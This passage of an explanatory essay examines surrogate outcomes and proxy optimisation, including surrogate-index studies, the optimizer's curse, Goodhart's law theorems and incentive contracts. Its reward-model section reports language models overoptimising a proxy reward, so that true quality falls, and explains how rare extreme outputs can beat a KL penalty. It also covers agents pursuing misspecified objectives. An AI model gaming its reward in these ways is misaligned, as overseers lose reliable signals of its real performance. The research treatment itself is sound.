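After six quarters, simple extrapolation gives 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's effect faded. The averages in the table imply an effect of about 5 points over the remaining 30 quarters, and only about 2 points over the last three years. The index gives 6.1 because its regression weights reflect the link between early and later work in the other three counties. There, people who worked in the first 18 months were more likely than others to be working years later, but the difference shrank with time.

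With only one quarter of data, the index gives 1.1 points, which is far too low. The programme had barely begun to have an effect, raising employment by 4.9 points in the first quarter and, as the averages imply, by about 12.5 points in the second. The other counties' records could not have predicted this jump from one quarter of data, because a person there who had a job in the first quarter wasn't necessarily getting a programme's help to find the next one. Surrogacy therefore failed badly. Among Riverside people with the same first-quarter record and background, those in the programme had an employment rate 5.2 points higher over the nine years. When Athey and colleagues repeated this check with six quarters of data, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

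The index's standard error after six quarters was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year result, though the paper's abstract gives a smaller reduction of 35 per cent. Much of what determines whether somebody has a job seven years later, such as an illness or a factory closure, is unrelated to the programme and adds noise to a comparison of the two groups. The index leaves this noise out by giving the same prediction to everyone with the same early record and background. It also leaves out any later effect of the programme that the early record doesn't reflect, so the extra precision is useful only if surrogacy holds.

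The comparability assumption failed a statistical test. Over the nine years, employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same background and the same records for the first six quarters, a larger gap than chance would explain. A uniform gap like this need not bias the estimated effect, because it affects the treatment and control groups equally and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The error would not have cancelled out if early jobs had lasted longer in one place than in another. Athey and colleagues also calculated what six quarters of data could establish without each assumption. Without surrogacy, the effect could have been anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, and without comparability, anything from a fall of 7.6 to a rise of 19.4. Most of the information in the estimate of 6.1 points therefore came from the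 assumptions.

The choice of six quarters also benefits from hindsight. A Riverside official with one quarter of data would have had no late results to show that 1.1 was wrong. But as more data came in, she could have seen the estimate rise each quarter until the sixth and then stay between about 5.8 and 6.5. An estimate that is still rising is a poor basis for a decision, although one that has settled could also be wrong. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of cases like GAIN, which covers one kind of programme in one state, to record which early measurements were enough for which kinds of programme.

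### Nine long trials in development economics

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, using nine randomised trials from Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The programmes included cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy for women depressed during pregnancy. The final results came 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each late outcome, the researchers calculated the trial's real effect. They then fitted a prediction formula to the control group, used it to estimate the effect from early measurements alone, and compared the two results.

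On average, the index underestimated the effect by about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly half the average true effect of 0.105. All the prediction methods tested, from a regression on a single early measurement to machine learning, also produced underestimates. Large effects tended to be underestimated the most. On the average trend line across the nine trials, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations corresponded to a predicted effect of about 0.09.

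Bernard and colleagues suggest that the index missed some of the ways the programmes worked. Deworming might raise adult income partly by keeping children in school, which the early surveys recorded, and partly by improving their social and emotional skills, which the surveys may not have recorded. If both effects are positive, counting only the first underestimates the total. Bernard and colleagues also point out that the predicted outcomes were bunched much more closely around the average than the real ones, and think this contributed to the underestimate. That explanation is weaker, because predictions from incomplete information are always bunched in this way, even when the index gets the treatment effect right.

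Bernard and colleagues found no sign that the index worked better where the early measurements predicted the late outcome well. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from almost 0 to 0.92, and the errors in the estimated effects were about as large at one end of that range as at the other. With only nine trials, they could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result fits the distinction between predicting patients' outcomes and predicting treatment effects in trials. A child's family background may predict her income at thirty very well, but a deworming pill doesn't change that background. Including family background in the formula therefore makes the predictions more accurate without adding any information about the pill's effect.

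The index did make the estimates more precise. Their standard errors averaged 52 per cent of those from the real late outcomes, close to the halving in GAIN.

Index estimates are too low on average but not in every case, so Bernard and colleagues go beyond their results when they suggest treating one as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's benefit. For their own prediction method, the error had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across cases. If the errors follow a bell curve around −0.05, more than a quarter of the estimates would be too high, and a donor choosing among programmes could not tell which ones.

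The test also made it easier for the index to do well in two ways. Fitting the formula to the same trial's control group almost guaranteed that the data were comparable, whereas in practice a researcher would have to use records from another place or time. Researchers also usually pay for a long follow-up when a programme has had promising early effects that they expect to last, and such late effects are probably the easiest to predict. On the other hand, none of the nine trials was designed for a surrogate index. The index might predict better in a trial that deliberately recorded the steps between the treatment and the outcome.

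### Online experiments

Online companies can test early signals far more often than development economists can, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 200 Netflix experiments on the algorithms that personalise what each subscriber sees. They built an index from the first 14 days of the measure they wanted to know at 63 days. Decisions based on this index matched those based on the 63-day results in about 95 per cent of cases.

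The high agreement partly reflects how few of the experiments had a clear effect. At two months, about 79 per cent of the results were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so calling every experiment inconclusive without looking at the data would have been right 79 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent figure also looks slightly too high. By the index, 86.5 per cent of results were inconclusive, so the two measures could agree in at most 92.5 per cent of cases. The two-month outcome was also an average over all 63 days, including the 14 days used for the index, so more than a fifth of the outcome was already known.

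Of the changes that the index would have launched, 79 per cent showed a clear gain at two months. The index picked out 65 per cent of all the changes that showed such a gain, and it never recommended a change that turned out to be clearly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable, because a company that runs two-week experiments can run up to four times as many and needs only about 53 per cent more to make up the loss. That works for a company with a steady supply of inexpensive changes to test, but a county with one job-training programme can't make up the loss by running more experiments.

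In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used an index of six months of revenue and reading habits to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount, with the aim of raising long-term revenue. Targeting based on the index did about as well as targeting based on the real long-term outcomes, and better than targeting based on simple short-term measures. The comparison rules out large losses from using the index, but it had too little statistical power to rule out smaller ones.

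Pandora, an internet radio company, got less encouraging results from a 21-month experiment that varied the number of adverts listeners heard. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, by Goli and colleagues. The effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. A listener may put up with more adverts for some time before giving up on the service. Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the long-term effects from ordinary listening data, without using the random assignment. Even with detailed statistical controls and comparisons of the same listeners over time, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

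The Netflix study defined the long term as two months, but at Pandora much of the effect had not yet appeared by then. Netflix's test could miss an effect that doubles between the second month and the twelfth. The Netflix result therefore shows that two-week measurements can substitute for two-month ones when a company changes its recommendations, but it provides little evidence about effects after a year or a decade.

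*Evaluating for the Long Term* came out of a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities compared their experience. Most thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run, except in areas such as content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to raise revenue. The paper cites a 2012 study in which Microsoft researchers could not find any experiment where a clear effect in one direction later became a clear effect in the other. Changes in size are more common. When Pinterest introduced badges, its number of daily users rose by 7 per cent at first but by only 2.5 per cent in the long run.

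The participants also agreed that the simplest proxy, the short-run version of the outcome itself, is often hard to improve on. For example, a company could forecast daily use in six months by measuring daily use this week. They saw exceptions for new products and for outcomes, such as travel bookings, that seldom happen during a short experiment. Many participants distrusted elaborate indices because managers want to know why a number has moved and lose faith in it when nobody can explain the change.

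This advice seems to contradict GAIN, where the short-run version of the outcome was wrong by nearly a factor of two and the index was close. The conclusions differ largely because they rest on different standards of success. The workshop's participants mostly asked whether early and late results would lead to the same decision, which usually depends on whether an effect is clearly positive. Simple extrapolation meets that standard in GAIN too, since 11.7 and 6.4 are both well above zero. But a county deciding whether the programme is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect, and an estimate nearly twice the true size could lead to the wrong choice.

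The workshop's evidence also comes from an unrepresentative set of experiments. Companies usually stop an experiment early if it shows a very large effect, especially a bad one, and keep long-running comparisons for their most important changes. They therefore have less evidence about how the effects of harmful changes develop than about those of beneficial ones. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. The participants suspect that published studies exaggerate how often effects change sign, because reversals make interesting papers. They may be right, but their own impression rests largely on experiments that ran long enough to show a late result.

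Companies with many past experiments can avoid some of the index's assumptions. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, studied 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability. One reason to expect surrogacy to fail is that online changes often stay in place. If a new home page still influences customers after the early measurements end, those measurements miss part of its effect. Hartog and colleagues instead treat each past experiment as a single case. They predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from the past experiments whose daily effects over the first 20 days were most like its own. On DoorDash's data this worked better than the index-style methods they compared it with, but it requires many completed long experiments, which few organisations outside the technology industry have.

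### Narrow confidence intervals

An estimate based on a surrogate index usually has a narrower confidence interval than one based on the late outcome, which makes it look more trustworthy. The interval accounts for chance error but not for error from failures of surrogacy or comparability. Sigerson and colleagues point out that it is particularly narrow when the early measurements explain little of the late outcome. Weak predictors give everybody nearly the same prediction, so the average prediction has a small standard error.

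In GAIN, the index's standard error was smallest after one quarter, at 0.3 points, when its estimate was furthest from the true effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, but the true effect was 6.4 points. As Athey and colleagues added more quarters, the estimate improved and the interval widened.

The average figures from the nine development trials show how misleading a typical confidence interval might be. Suppose a long trial could measure an effect with a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations. An index with 52 per cent of that standard error and a bias of −0.05 would, on average, be about as far from the truth as the long trial, and would be available years earlier. Someone who needed only a best guess might reasonably prefer the index. But its 95 per cent confidence interval would contain the true effect only about half the time. Enlarging the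 trial would make the interval even less reliable, because it would shrink while the bias stayed the same.

A researcher could instead widen the interval to account for the index's past errors. Bernard and colleagues mention that researchers could correct a new estimate by the average bias in their nine trials, if the new trial is similar enough to those. The correction would add 0.05 to the estimate, but the bias varied from case to case, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. For a programme with a typical true effect of 0.105 standard deviations, allowing for that variation would give an interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.28, which includes zero effect even before adding any chance error.

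## What happens when options are chosen for their proxy score?

A donor who uses a surrogate index to estimate the effect of each of a hundred programmes will usually fund the one with the highest estimate. That estimate will probably be too high, even if the estimates are right on average and nobody has tried to influence them.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose each of the 100 programmes has a true value, which nobody will know for years, and an early score, which equals the true value plus an error. The values and errors are both normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The errors are independent of the values, so a good programme is as likely as a bad one to get a lucky score.

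Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, and the programme with the best score has a true value of about 1.77 on average. If the donor could see the true values, she could pick a programme worth about 2.51 on average.

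The winning score is therefore about twice the programme's true value. Decision analysts call this overestimate the *optimizer's curse*, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) notes that it arises even when each option's estimate is unbiased. Choosing by score still works much better than choosing at random, which would give an average value of 0.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normally distributed values and errors:

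expected value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

The donor can use this formula to correct the scores. The correction lowers her expectations, but it can change her choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, she would correct a score of 4 from a small pilot with an error variance of 4 to 4 × 1/5, or 0.8. She would correct a score of 2 from a larger pilot with an error variance of 1 to 2 × 1/2, or 1, so the programme with the lower score has the higher expected value.

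With 10,000 programmes to choose from, the top-scoring one would have an average score of about 5.45 and an average true value of about 2.72. In this model, a longer list always increases its average true value, though it also increases the overestimate.

### Errors with heavier tails than values

That result depends on extreme errors being as rare as extreme values. Some quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values far more often than they would under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

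Suppose a programme's proxy score is 10, which is the sum of its true value and an error. It may have a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. If values and errors are both normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. Now suppose values are still normal but errors follow a power law, with a likelihood proportional to 1/x⁴. An error of 10 is then only 16 times less likely than an error of 5, while a value of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a value of 0. The programme is therefore about 17,000 times as likely to have an average value and an error of 10 as to have a value of 5 and an error of 5.

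Kwa and colleagues prove two results about what happens when someone keeps only the options that score at least t and then raises t. Both results require the value, V, and the error, X, to be independent.

- *Selection ends up achieving nothing.* The average value of the selected options, E[V | X + V ≥ t], approaches the average of all options, E[V]. This happens if V has a finite mean, X is *subexponential*, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, meaning that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1. Subexponential means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, so a very large total almost always comes from one huge error.
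- *Selection keeps working.* The average value of the selected options grows without limit. This happens if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 and V has a finite mean and no upper limit.

Normally distributed errors meet the condition for selection to keep working. Exponentially distributed errors meet neither set of conditions, because the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls by the same factor with each extra unit of size.

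*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out how the value of the chosen options changes as selection approaches the limit. In several of its cases, value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all options. When the proxy's errors are exponentially distributed, stricter selection raises the average value of the chosen options at first and then has no further effect. When the errors follow a power law, that average rises, peaks and then falls back towards 0.5, the average of all options.

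During the fall, the options with the highest scores tend to be the worse ones. To pass a threshold of 3, an option with a value of 1 needs an error of at least 2, while one with a value of 0 needs an error of at least 3. Power-law errors above a given minimum exceed it by an average amount proportional to that minimum. For the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their charts, this average excess is two thirds of the minimum. So among the options that pass, the scores of those with a value of 1 average about 4.3, and the scores of those with a value of 0 average 5.

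El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a "strong" Goodhart's law and describe further selection as harmful, though it is harmful only compared with selecting less strictly. If the errors are independent of the values, a better option is at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so the selected options are on average at least as good as options picked at random.

They also estimate how strict selection can safely be. With power-law errors and a value limited to a fixed range, a correlation of 0.9 between score and value justifies selecting no more strictly than roughly the top half of the options. A correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14 per cent. These severe limits don't apply generally. There is no such limit with normal errors, and if the values have a heavier power-law tail than the errors, the score predicts value very well among the top options. Even when the errors have the heavier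 tail, problems may appear only under very strict selection. In one example where both followed power laws and the errors' standard deviation was 1/256 of the values', problems began only at about the top one in four million.

A donor therefore needs to know whether, at the extremes, her programmes differ more in their real value or in the error in their proxy scores. Past data may not help her much, because extreme cases are rare in any sample and she can't separate value from error until the long-term outcomes are known.

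### Errors that depend on the value

In practice, errors often depend on the true values. For example, a charity's weakest programmes may keep the worst records, so their estimates vary the most and one of them could easily top the list.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of value and have no heavy tails, yet selection stops working. The values are normal with a variance of 1. Options with values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all the others are measured perfectly. A very high score nearly always belongs to a middling option with a large error. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the selected options approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because options near the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to score as high. Either way, the average stays low, whereas with independent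 normal errors it would grow without limit.

Choosing options by proxy score can also do worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but have heavier tails where the value is lower. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the selected options falls without limit. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options would not reveal this problem.

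*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, compares normal and heavy-tailed errors when the errors depend on the value. If value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average value of the options that score above a high threshold m is close to

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This grows with m whenever a + c is positive, that is, whenever the score and the value are positively correlated. So in the normal case, a positively correlated proxy remains useful under any amount of selection, though it distinguishes the top options less and less well. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign".

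The result is much worse in their heavy-tailed example, where the average value of the selected options falls toward 0 as the threshold rises. Across all options, the value has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the errors tend to be larger where the value is smaller. With one set of parameters, options that score above 20 have an average value of about 0.0025. The heavy tail doesn't fully explain this drop, which is faster when the errors' tail is lighter. How the errors depend on the value also matters.

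### What the proxy leaves out

So far, someone has picked from a fixed list of options. People can often also change an option to raise its score, but the time or money they spend on what the proxy counts can't go to anything else. This can cause harm even if the proxy measures what it counts without error.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the state of the world as a list of features. Raising any feature increases true value but uses limited resources, so only some states are feasible. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. The proxy increases with the features it counts and ignores at least one other.

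They prove that if someone keeps improving the proxy and the state of the world settles down, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest level. Suppose an omitted feature were still above that level. Reducing it slightly would free resources without lowering the proxy, and spending them on a feature the proxy counts would raise the proxy. So the proxy could not yet have been at its maximum.

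Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its value is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement each at 1 and diversity and well-being each at 7, for a total value of 16, and that no feature can fall below 0. As the designers shift resources towards the proxy, total value first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features are at 5. But the proxy can still go up, so they continue until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

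The theorem about omitted features doesn't by itself imply that value falls, because an omitted feature might matter less than what replaces it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called *compactness*. For every number u, the states that are within the resource limit and have a value of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that exceeds the resource limit or has a value below u. They prove that compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

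### Neth's objections and replacements

Neth illustrates the problem with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The feasible states are those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither feature below 0. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximising the proxy instead lowers y to 0 and raises x to about 4.25, since 2^4.25 + 2^0 is about 20.

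Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. The middle column of the table assumes that the person maximising x uses up the spare resources before giving up any y.

| Starting point | Value at the start | Value once spare resources are used up | Value when x is at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Maximising the proxy does harm when starting from (3, 3). It slightly improves the world when starting from (2, 2), although stopping earlier would have improved it much more.

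Compactness holds for both starting points, so it can't explain why only one of them leads to harm. Neth's first objection is that compactness is too weak a condition in this respect. It guarantees harm only if an omitted feature can fall far enough, and here y can't fall below 0.

He also objects that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. For example, if value is measured as 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)) instead of x + y, it always lies between 0 and 1. The states keep the same order and maximising x does the same kind of damage, but compactness no longer holds. A condition meant to explain when a proxy does harm should not depend on the scale chosen for value.

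Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best feasible state. The condition holds in his example from any starting point, because y is 3.32 in the best state.

*Actual Balance* requires that some feature omitted from the proxy is currently above its lowest level, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present state. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. It holds at (3, 3), where the current value is 6, because the value can't exceed 4.25 without any y. It fails at (2, 2), where the current value is 4.

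Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the status quo. But it is useful because people can often judge whether that is true without being able to measure the feature. For example, members of a university department may have no good measure of how significant its papers are, but they can be fairly sure that the department would be worse than it is now if its papers had no significance, even if it published many more of them.

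The results describe where optimisation ends up but not how soon value starts to fall, so they don't show whether optimising a proxy modestly is safe. The proof about omitted features also requires that it is always possible to give up some of an omitted feature to get more of a counted one. Neth points out that the proof covers correlated proxies too, such as a school's test scores. It applies if lesson time spent on test technique replaces teaching that would help pupils later, but not if the same reading lesson improves both the scores and the pupils' later lives, because then the required trade-off is missing.

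### Experiments with reward models

Researchers can test these ideas unusually directly in machine learning, because they can vary how hard they optimise a proxy and measure a stand-in for the outcome at every step. Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Its score is a proxy for what people would prefer.

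Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiments in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

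The researchers raised the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score, much as the donor picks the top programme from a list. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the answers from those of the original model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the original model's average gold score is set to 0, these formulas fit the gold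 scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β, so doubling the best distance loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimisation.

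Normally distributed errors that are independent of the true values can't explain the fall, because the formula for correcting the donor's scores implies that expected value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failures, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike any in the proxy model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

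The gold judge only approximates human preferences, so the experiments measured how far the proxy departed from the judge, but not how well the judge matched those preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the outcome. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these curves well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact formula.

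Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. If the errors are also light-tailed, they must depend on the true quality of the answers to produce a fall like the one Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is the likely explanation. They add that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

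A common safeguard is to penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to 0. It can do this by very rarely producing answers with extremely high scores. If one answer in 100,000 scores a million, it adds 10 to the average while nearly all the answers stay the same. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a rise in the score reflects better answers.

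Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and trained proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. The gain in gold score at that n grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

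The expected maximum of n normal draws follows the same pattern, growing roughly as √(2 log n). In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the number of comparisons and the KL divergence allowed both limit the possible gain, so the sensible amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41 per cent.

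There is strong evidence for such slow growth but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy model, a formula with log M in place of √(log M) fitted about equally well. With noise-free labels, the square root fitted better for the two larger models.

### Limiting the pressure

If a proxy helps at first and does harm later, one remedy is to keep updating it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value can keep rising if someone regularly updates the proxy to count the features where extra resources currently add the most value, as long as the changes between updates are small and don't waste resources. Neth objects that this requires knowing how much each feature matters in each state, and people use proxies largely because they lack that knowledge.

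Another remedy is to keep the imperfect proxy and limit how hard people or machines can pursue it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyse this for an artificial agent that receives only limited information about what its designer values. A highly capable agent knows what its actions will lead to and chooses whatever maximises the proxy. Under their assumptions, such an agent avoids catastrophe only if the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about the designer's values, and they argue that this amount would be impractically large in complex environments. An agent that knows nothing is safer in their model, since a robot with random controls, for example, would fall over.

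The basic version of this result assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This makes proxies look worse than they are in practice, because similar outcomes usually have similar values and a reward model can learn from that similarity. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but learning the value of one group still reveals nothing about the others.

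They then limit the agent. It maximises

λ × expected proxy score − KL divergence from the baseline

where the baseline is the best that an agent could do without any information, and λ is the strength of optimisation. When λ is close to 0, the agent stays near the baseline, and as λ grows it pursues the proxy more single-mindedly. Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some value of λ above 0 produce better results on average than the baseline. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It requires several equally good baseline policies that sometimes differ in how well they really turn out, so that even a little information can help the agent choose among them.

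The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist. A designer who already has a proxy can't use the theorem to tell whether that proxy is suitable or how strongly to optimise it. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold score to check at every step. When the goal is slow, people may optimise past the peak long before the outcome shows any harm, a problem Neth notes for delayed effects in general.

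## What changes when people are rewarded for the score?

Teachers and hospital managers usually know which score their pay or job depends on, and they can change what they do in response. The people who run a donor's hundred programmes may never learn how she ranked them.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists used to explain weak bonuses mainly by risk. Measured output depends partly on luck, and a worker who dislikes unpredictable income will want extra pay to accept it. Risk doesn't explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even where output is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained this by supposing that a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

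Suppose a teacher willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The head teacher asks her to spend 20 hours on tested skills and 20 on curiosity, and she does. Then the head offers a bonus for each test point. Only the hours on tested skills now earn her extra money, so even a tiny bonus leads her to spend all her time on them. If the school thinks an education without curiosity is worthless, the best bonus is zero, however accurate the test is.

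Most real teachers care how they spend their time and would move only some of it, so a weak bonus may be better than none. The result also requires the tasks to compete. If studying pupils' mistakes in arithmetic helps a teacher interest them in mathematics, a bonus for arithmetic can improve both their arithmetic and their interest. Where tasks do compete, in the model it is better to split them up, so that one person does the easily measured work for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to ones in which firms also rely on many non-financial instruments.

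Fixed wages are common, as the model predicts, but firms may pay them for other reasons, such as the cost of measuring output. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) note in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that economists have tended to treat the mere existence of a practice in real companies as evidence that it is optimal. Evidence about what happens when somebody introduces a target is more informative.

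### Baker's measure of distortion

George Baker, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), analysed how much an employer loses by rewarding an imperfect metric. In a simple version, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Write e for the list of efforts, f for the value that a unit of effort on each task creates, and g for the amount by which it raises the metric. Then

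value = f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + …

metric = g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

cost of effort = ½ e·e = ½(e₁² + e₂² + …)

The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of the metric. A little more effort on task 1 earns the worker bg₁ per unit and costs her e₁ per unit, so she stops when e₁ = bg₁. The same holds for every task, which gives e = bg. The value she creates, minus the cost of her effort, is then

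b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

This is highest when b = (f·g)/(g·g), where it equals (f·g)²/(2 g·g). If the employer could pay for value directly, the worker would choose e = f and the net gain would be ½ f·f. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of the attainable gain that the best bonus achieves:

(f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. The salary doesn't appear because it only divides the gain between employer and worker.

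Suppose a teacher has two equally valuable tasks and the test measures only the first. Then f = (1, 1), g = (1, 0) and the angle is 45 degrees. The best bonus is 1, and half the attainable gain is lost because she does nothing on the second task. If the second task is instead drilling for the test, which raises scores but has no value, then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The angle is still 45 degrees and half the gain is still lost, but the best bonus is only 0.5.

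| Bonus | Net gain if the test omits a valuable task | Net gain if the test also rewards drilling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | −0.75 |
| *Attainable with a perfect metric* | *1* | *0.5* |

Employers should reward a metric less when it rewards drilling. They should also reward it less when it omits a task that gets harder as people work on the rewarded one, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. In Baker's model, working on one task doesn't make the other any harder, so the best bonus in the first example is 1, the same as for a perfect metric. John and colleagues' summary of this research, that employers should reward a metric less whenever it captures the goal imperfectly, is therefore too broad.

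The angle depends on how a worker's effort changes the metric and the value, not on how closely the two correlate across workers. Test scores could therefore predict pupils' later success and still be a poor basis for a bonus, just as extra heartbeats predicted deaths but were a poor target for drugs. Nobody knows f well enough to calculate the angle for a slow goal, but a head teacher can list the ways her staff could raise the score and ask which of them would help the pupils.

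### Manipulation and surrogation

People who shift effort towards the measured task are still doing a kind of work their employer wanted, but people can also raise the score without doing that work. John and colleagues describe typists at Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, who were paid per keystroke and apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Staff at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts customers had not asked for.

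People can sometimes raise their score just by changing the timing of their results. In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, Mihnea Moldoveanu imagines a saleswoman who earns a quarterly commission of 10 per cent on the first $1 million of sales, 15 per cent on the second million and 20 per cent on anything more. If she sells $4 million evenly over a year, she earns $400,000. If she arranges for all the deals to close in one quarter, she earns $650,000 for the same sales.

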